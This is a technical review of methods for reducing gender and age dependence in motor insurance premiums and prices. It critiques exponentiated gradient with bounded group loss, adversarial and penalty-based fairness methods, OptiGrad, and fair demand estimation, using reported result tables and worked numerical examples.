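*Measuring and Mitigating Biases in Motor Insurance Pricing* (Moriah, Vermet and Charpentier, 2023) tests exponentiated gradient on an insurer's confidential records of cover for broken car glass, from policies that began between 2015 and 2020. Only 2.7% of the records had a claim, and the average claim was €580. Gender was the sensitive attribute, and 58.4% of the main drivers were men. All the policyholders had chosen the same mileage package, which removes one reason for men and women to differ.

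The largest claim was €1,825, while the average predicted premium on the 14,000 test policies was about €26. A 40-step grid covering all claims would have steps of €46, so a typical premium would round down to zero.

Moriah and colleagues predicted the pure premium directly with a generalised linear model, which they preferred to random forests and boosted trees because it was easier to interpret and put into production. They measured dependence on gender mainly with the *HGR coefficient*, the highest correlation that can be obtained by transforming the premium and gender. It is 0 only if the two are independent, and its maximum is 1. They measured accuracy with root-mean-square error (RMSE) and the overall price level with the loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums.

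Leaving gender out of the model lowered the HGR only from 32.68% to 28.97%. Other features carried much of the same information. In one risk zone, for instance, men made up 82% of the people with cars worth over €30,000. Moriah and colleagues also tried including gender and then averaging the predictions for men and women, as the discrimination-free price does, and found similar dependence. They used the model without gender as the reference for comparing five corrections.

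| Method | HGR | RMSE | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, without gender | 28.97% | 164.21 | 99.71% |
| Deleting features related to gender | 18.25% | 170.61 | 99.30% |
| Removing linear correlation with gender | 27.66% | 163.03 | 99.79% |
| Adding synthetic records | 28.05% | 164.88 | 99.69% |
| Exponentiated gradient | 31.74% | 164.30 | 99.70% |
| Adjusting premiums towards similar drivers of the other gender | 29.05% | 164.72 | 99.39% |

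Exponentiated gradient increased the dependence on gender and made the predictions very slightly worse. Only deleting the second driver, gearbox, fuel type and vehicle price from the model reduced the dependence much.

Deletion increases RMSE by 3.9%, but most of the RMSE comes from chance in who breaks a windscreen, so a small percentage increase can reflect large changes in premiums. The mean squared error rises by about 2,140. If the reference model estimated expected costs well, that would correspond to a typical change of about €46 per premium, which is more than the average premium.

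Small differences in the HGR column may be noise. Moriah and colleagues tried 100 strengths of correction when removing linear correlation and found no clear relation between strength and fairness. The 2.8-point rise after exponentiated gradient is therefore weak evidence that the method does harm, though fair evidence that it did not help.

The size of the gap in average premiums is also unclear. Moriah and colleagues report that men's average predicted premium was 27% higher than women's under the reference model. But their totals for the test policies imply that men's average was only 2% higher per policy, and 10% lower per year of exposure. An insurer seeking mean parity would have to choose which average to equalize before it could tell which group needs the correction.

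### Why the constraint did not help

The study's fairness constraint was bounded group loss, which caps each group's average prediction error at ζ. To find the tightest workable cap, Moriah and colleagues started at ζ = 0.00001 and multiplied it by 10 until the algorithm converged, which first happened at ζ = 0.1.

They do not say how they scaled the loss, so the cap of 0.1 is hard to interpret. An RMSE of 164 means a mean squared error of about 27,000, so no model could come near that cap if the loss were in euros. If they divided all amounts by the largest claim, the mean squared error would be about 0.008. Since men and women each make up over 40% of the drivers, neither group's error could then exceed about 0.02. The cap would have no effect, and the loop would return roughly the ordinary model. The RMSE barely changed, which fits this explanation.

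The range of caps they tried, however, suggests that the loss was on a larger scale. For smaller values of ζ, they also capped each person's contribution to the loss at M, with M between 0.5 and 500, and searched grids of 3,000 points, but the results were worse. A cap of 500 would have no effect on a loss that never exceeds 1.

Limiting each policy's loss to at most M is risky when claims are rare, because a model that sets every premium to zero can still meet a cap on the average loss. Suppose the loss is in squared euros and M is 0.5. A model that predicts zero for everyone has no loss on the 97.3% of policies without a claim and a loss of 0.5 on the rest. Its average loss is 0.0135, well below a cap of 0.1.

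Even a well-scaled cap would probably not have reduced the dependence on gender. Moriah and colleagues acknowledge that similar errors for men and women do not make premiums independent of gender. The problem is especially severe with claims data. Suppose every claim costs €600, and 5% of men and 4% of women have one each year.

| Premium for men / women | Mean squared error, men | Mean squared error, women |
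|---|---|---|
| 30 / 24 | 17,100 | 13,824 |
| 27 / 27 | 17,109 | 13,833 |

Closing the whole premium gap changes each group's error by 9, so in practice a cap on error can't be used to choose between the price lists with and without the gap. The men's error is larger mainly because they have more claims, and no price can bring it below 17,100. If the cap binds, the loop gives men more weight in training, which may even help the model learn features that distinguish them.

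Moriah and colleagues also introduce the constraint as equal expected error but then restate it as an upper limit on each group's error, which is a different requirement. Both rows of the table satisfy a cap of 18,000, although the men's error is about 3,300 higher than the women's.

The glass-breakage study calls demographic parity for continuous outcomes "an unresolved challenge" for this method. It cites the 2018 classification paper but not *Fair Regression*, which gave an algorithm for that problem in 2019. There appears to be no published test of the 2019 algorithm on insurance prices. The study is therefore evidence about bounded group loss, and how well a reduction can equalise premiums across groups is still an open question.

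### Other ways to equalise premiums

*A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning* instead enforces parity on motor insurance data by training a pricing model against an adversary. On claim counts, a version with an autoencoder (a network that compresses its inputs) beat the traditional fair pricing model at every level of predictive performance.

*Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (Lee, Antonio and colleagues, 2025) instead adds a penalty to the training loss, based on *distance covariance*, which detects both linear and nonlinear dependence between predictions and the protected attributes. The penalty handles continuous attributes such as age, and combinations such as age and gender, without a separate multiplier for each group. The model needs the attributes only in training. The penalty compares every pair of records, so computation grows with the square of the sample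 size, and 100,000 policies produce about 5 billion pairs. The user also has to choose the penalty's strength, which Lee and colleagues suggest doing by plotting how far apart the groups' prediction distributions remain.

*Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* compares several corrections on two motor data sets, one with 100,000 liability policies and one with 17,001 policy records from 2003 and 2004. The comparison does not include exponentiated gradient. The table gives the paper's results for boosted trees on the larger data set.

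| Method | RMSE | Women's average premium as a share of men's |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate, using gender | 459.10 | 74% |
| Gender left out | 462.37 | 89% |
| Discrimination-free price | 461.30 | 88% |
| Rank correction | 461.32 | 89% |
| Synthetic control | 462.90 | 89% |
| Features with gender's linear effect removed | 465.78 | 95% |
| Combined model | 462.71 | 94% |

*Synthetic control* here means estimating the claim each customer would have made if they were the other gender, then training on the average of that estimate and the actual claim.

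The rank correction should have done much better, with a ratio close to 100%, because it gives men and women the same distribution of premiums by construction. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* attributes the weak result to the correction leaving the model's use of proxies unchanged, but the correction works regardless of how the model arrived at its predictions. Claim frequency and claim cost may have been corrected separately, which can fail in the way the earlier example showed. The data used to fit the correction may also have differed from the data used to test it.

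The combined model merges the synthetic control model and the one with adjusted features. A small neural network sets the weight each gets for each customer. The NSGA-II genetic algorithm sets the network's parameters. It combines and randomly alters a population of candidate networks, keeping those that no other candidate beats on all four goals: accuracy, equal average premiums, similar prices for similar customers, and prices that would not change with a customer's gender. A scoring rule then selects one candidate, with weights of 30% on each of the first three goals and 10% on the last.

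This approach can handle fairness measures that have no gradient and do not fit the reduction's linear form, but it lacks the reduction's guarantees. The search on the larger data set used 50 candidates and 25 generations, and nothing shows how far the result is from the best possible trade-off. The user also can't set a slack in advance and know that the price list will meet it.

The combined model also has a legal problem. Like Xin and Huang's parity model, it adjusts each new customer's features for gender, so the insurer has to know the customer's gender to quote a price. This contradicts the claim in *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* that the model needs gender only to prepare the data.

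The same study examined who would gain from fairer prices. On the larger data set, young women paid more than their expected cost and young men paid less. To gauge adverse selection, the study sorted policyholders by how much a fair model would change their premiums and compared their actual claims. Fair generalised linear models tended to attract customers who cost less to insure, while fair boosted trees, though more accurate, tended to attract those who cost more.

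### Parity in the price a customer is charged

All these studies correct the pure premium, which few customers see. Charging more to people who are unlikely to switch can break parity again (see the previous section). Grari and Detyniecki (2024) therefore argue in *OptiGrad* for imposing parity on the final price, which is the pure premium multiplied by a commercial coefficient. If two groups have the same pure premium of 300, but the group that shops around less has a coefficient of 1.6 and the other has 1.2, the first pays 480 and the second 360.

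Grari and Detyniecki tested this on 46,129 car insurance quotes, a public data set enlarged with synthetic records. They first optimised prices without any fairness constraint, varying how much the insurer valued sales relative to margin. The dependence between price and age was highest when the share of customers accepting their quote was very low (about 23%) or high (about 27%), and lower in between. An insurer could therefore change how much its prices depend on age by changing its sales target, without changing its risk model.

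OptiGrad trains a model for the commercial coefficient by gradient descent. Its objective rewards expected margin and sales, and penalises dependence between the final price and the protected attribute. Two other networks estimate that dependence as an HGR coefficient during training. The insurer needs the protected attribute only in training. The commercial coefficient stays between fixed limits, which were 1.2 and 1.6 in the experiments.

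| HGR between price and attribute | Training data, no penalty | Training data, strongest penalty | Test data, no penalty | Test data, strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Employment status | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

The trade-off between margin and sales stayed about the same except at the strongest penalty, so insurers in this experiment could remove a fair amount of the prices' dependence on age and employment without losing much margin or sales. The prices never became independent of either attribute. The partly synthetic data and the simple model of customer demand limit how far these results apply to a real market.

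The 2019 reduction could in principle set prices in the same way, because its cost-sensitive step only needs a cost for each possible output. For example, a customer with a pure premium of 300 might accept a price of 360 with probability 30%, 420 with probability 20% and 480 with probability 10%. The expected margins are then 18, 24 and 18. Raising the price from 360 to 420 increases the expected margin by 6, and raising it again to 480 reduces it by 6, so the two steps have costs of −6 and 6. The loop adds its fairness penalties to these costs. A minimum sales rate can be included as one more inequality because it is an average over all customers.

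The insurer would then have to draw each customer's price at random from the mixture. Averaging the prices instead could break parity, and could also lower the margin, since the average of two profitable prices need not be profitable. OptiGrad avoids the mixture by producing a single price, but it does not guarantee either margin or parity.

Two groups can be quoted the same distribution of prices while their buyers pay different prices on average. Suppose an insurer quotes 400 to half of each group and 500 to the other half. In group a, 30% accept at either price. In group b, 30% accept at 400 but only 10% at 500. The buyers in group a pay 450 on average and those in group b pay 425, even though the quotes satisfy demographic parity.

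### Does a fair demand estimate give fair prices?

A seller that sets prices from a demand model can impose fairness either when it estimates demand or when it chooses prices. Elmachtoub, Kim and Tan (2026) compare these two options in *Learning Fair Demand Models*. Their basic model has two groups, a straight-line demand curve for each, and a seller who charges each group the price that maximises estimated profit.

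Equalising prediction errors is a poor way to get fair prices. If one group's demand is noisier, the seller cannot reduce that group's error, so it has to equalise the errors by predicting the other group's demand less accurately. It can do this by either overestimating or underestimating that demand. Suppose the other group buys 100 − p units at price p, and production costs nothing. The best price is 50. An estimate of 100 − 0.8p and an estimate of 100 − 1.2p are equally wrong, but the first leads to a price of 62.50 and the second to 41.67. Both estimates satisfy the fairness constraint, and which price customers get can depend on the default settings of the optimisation software.

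Bounded group loss avoids this problem because it never requires worse predictions. Agarwal and colleagues point out that it amounts to minimising the worst group's loss. But Elmachtoub and colleagues show that this goal has no effect on prices in their model, because each group has its own demand curve and ordinary estimation already minimises both groups' errors.

Constraining prices directly works better, but the result then depends on the stage at which the constraint is applied. Suppose two groups buy 100 − p and 100 − 2p units at price p, so the revenue-maximizing prices are 50 and 25, and the seller wants to narrow the gap by 3, from 25 to 22.

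If the method adjusts the prices, it minimizes lost profit. Moving a price away from its best value loses twice as much profit in the second group, so the first group's price falls by 2, to 48, and the second's rises by 1, to 26. If the method adjusts the demand estimates, it minimizes prediction error. The same small change in the estimated slope moves the first group's price four times as far as the second's, so minimizing squared error puts about 16/17 of the price change on the first group. The prices become roughly 47.18 and 25.18, both lower than when the method adjusts prices directly.

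This assumes that the seller's past prices were similar in the two groups. Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that for small corrections, with equal market sizes and equal average squared past prices, constraining prices at the estimation stage is better for consumers. The result reverses for equal *demand*, meaning that the same share of each group buys. The less price-sensitive group buys more to begin with, so equalising demand raises its price, and doing so at the estimation stage raises it further.

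They also ran a case study based on a Swedish survey that asked people whether they would buy a vaccine against tick-borne encephalitis at a randomly assigned price. After exclusions, the survey covered 1,151 people, whom they divided into lower-income and higher-income groups. They simulated purchases from a fitted demand model so they could calculate the true effects. The table shows profit and *consumer surplus*, the amount by which buyers value the product above its price, each as a percentage of its level without a fairness constraint.

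| Gap to close | Stage | Profit / surplus, 40% reduction required | Profit / surplus, full closure required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Estimation | 100.0 / 92.0 | 99.6 / 91.9 |
| Average price | Estimation | 99.4 / 111.4 | 99.3 / 106.9 |
| Average price | Pricing | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
| Share who buy | Estimation | 89.2 / 57.4 | 93.1 / 111.3 |
| Share who buy | Pricing | 100.0 / 99.9 | 99.6 / 99.8 |

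Requiring equal prediction errors across groups reduced consumer surplus by 8% and brought the seller little benefit. Constraining average prices at the estimation stage raised consumer surplus by 11% and lowered profit by 0.65%. However, the resulting model did not fully close the price gap on new data, while a constraint at the pricing stage did.

When fairness is measured by the share who buy, Elmachtoub and colleagues conclude that imposing it at the pricing stage is better for everyone. This holds for reductions in the gap of up to 80%. When the gap is fully closed, imposing fairness at the estimation stage gives consumers a higher surplus, but the erratic figures at smaller reductions are a good reason not to rely on it.

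The price constraint is mean parity. A seller can equalise two groups' average prices by charging one person an absurd price, so Elmachtoub and colleagues capped individual prices at 2,000 kronor. An insurer that uses a reduction to enforce mean parity on its prices would need a similar cap.

The seller in these results also has the same unit cost for every customer. An insurer's cost depends on who buys, so a price cut that brings in many high-risk drivers can lose money even if it raises sales. To extend these results to insurance, a study would have to model claims and demand together, then measure parity in the prices customers actually pay.
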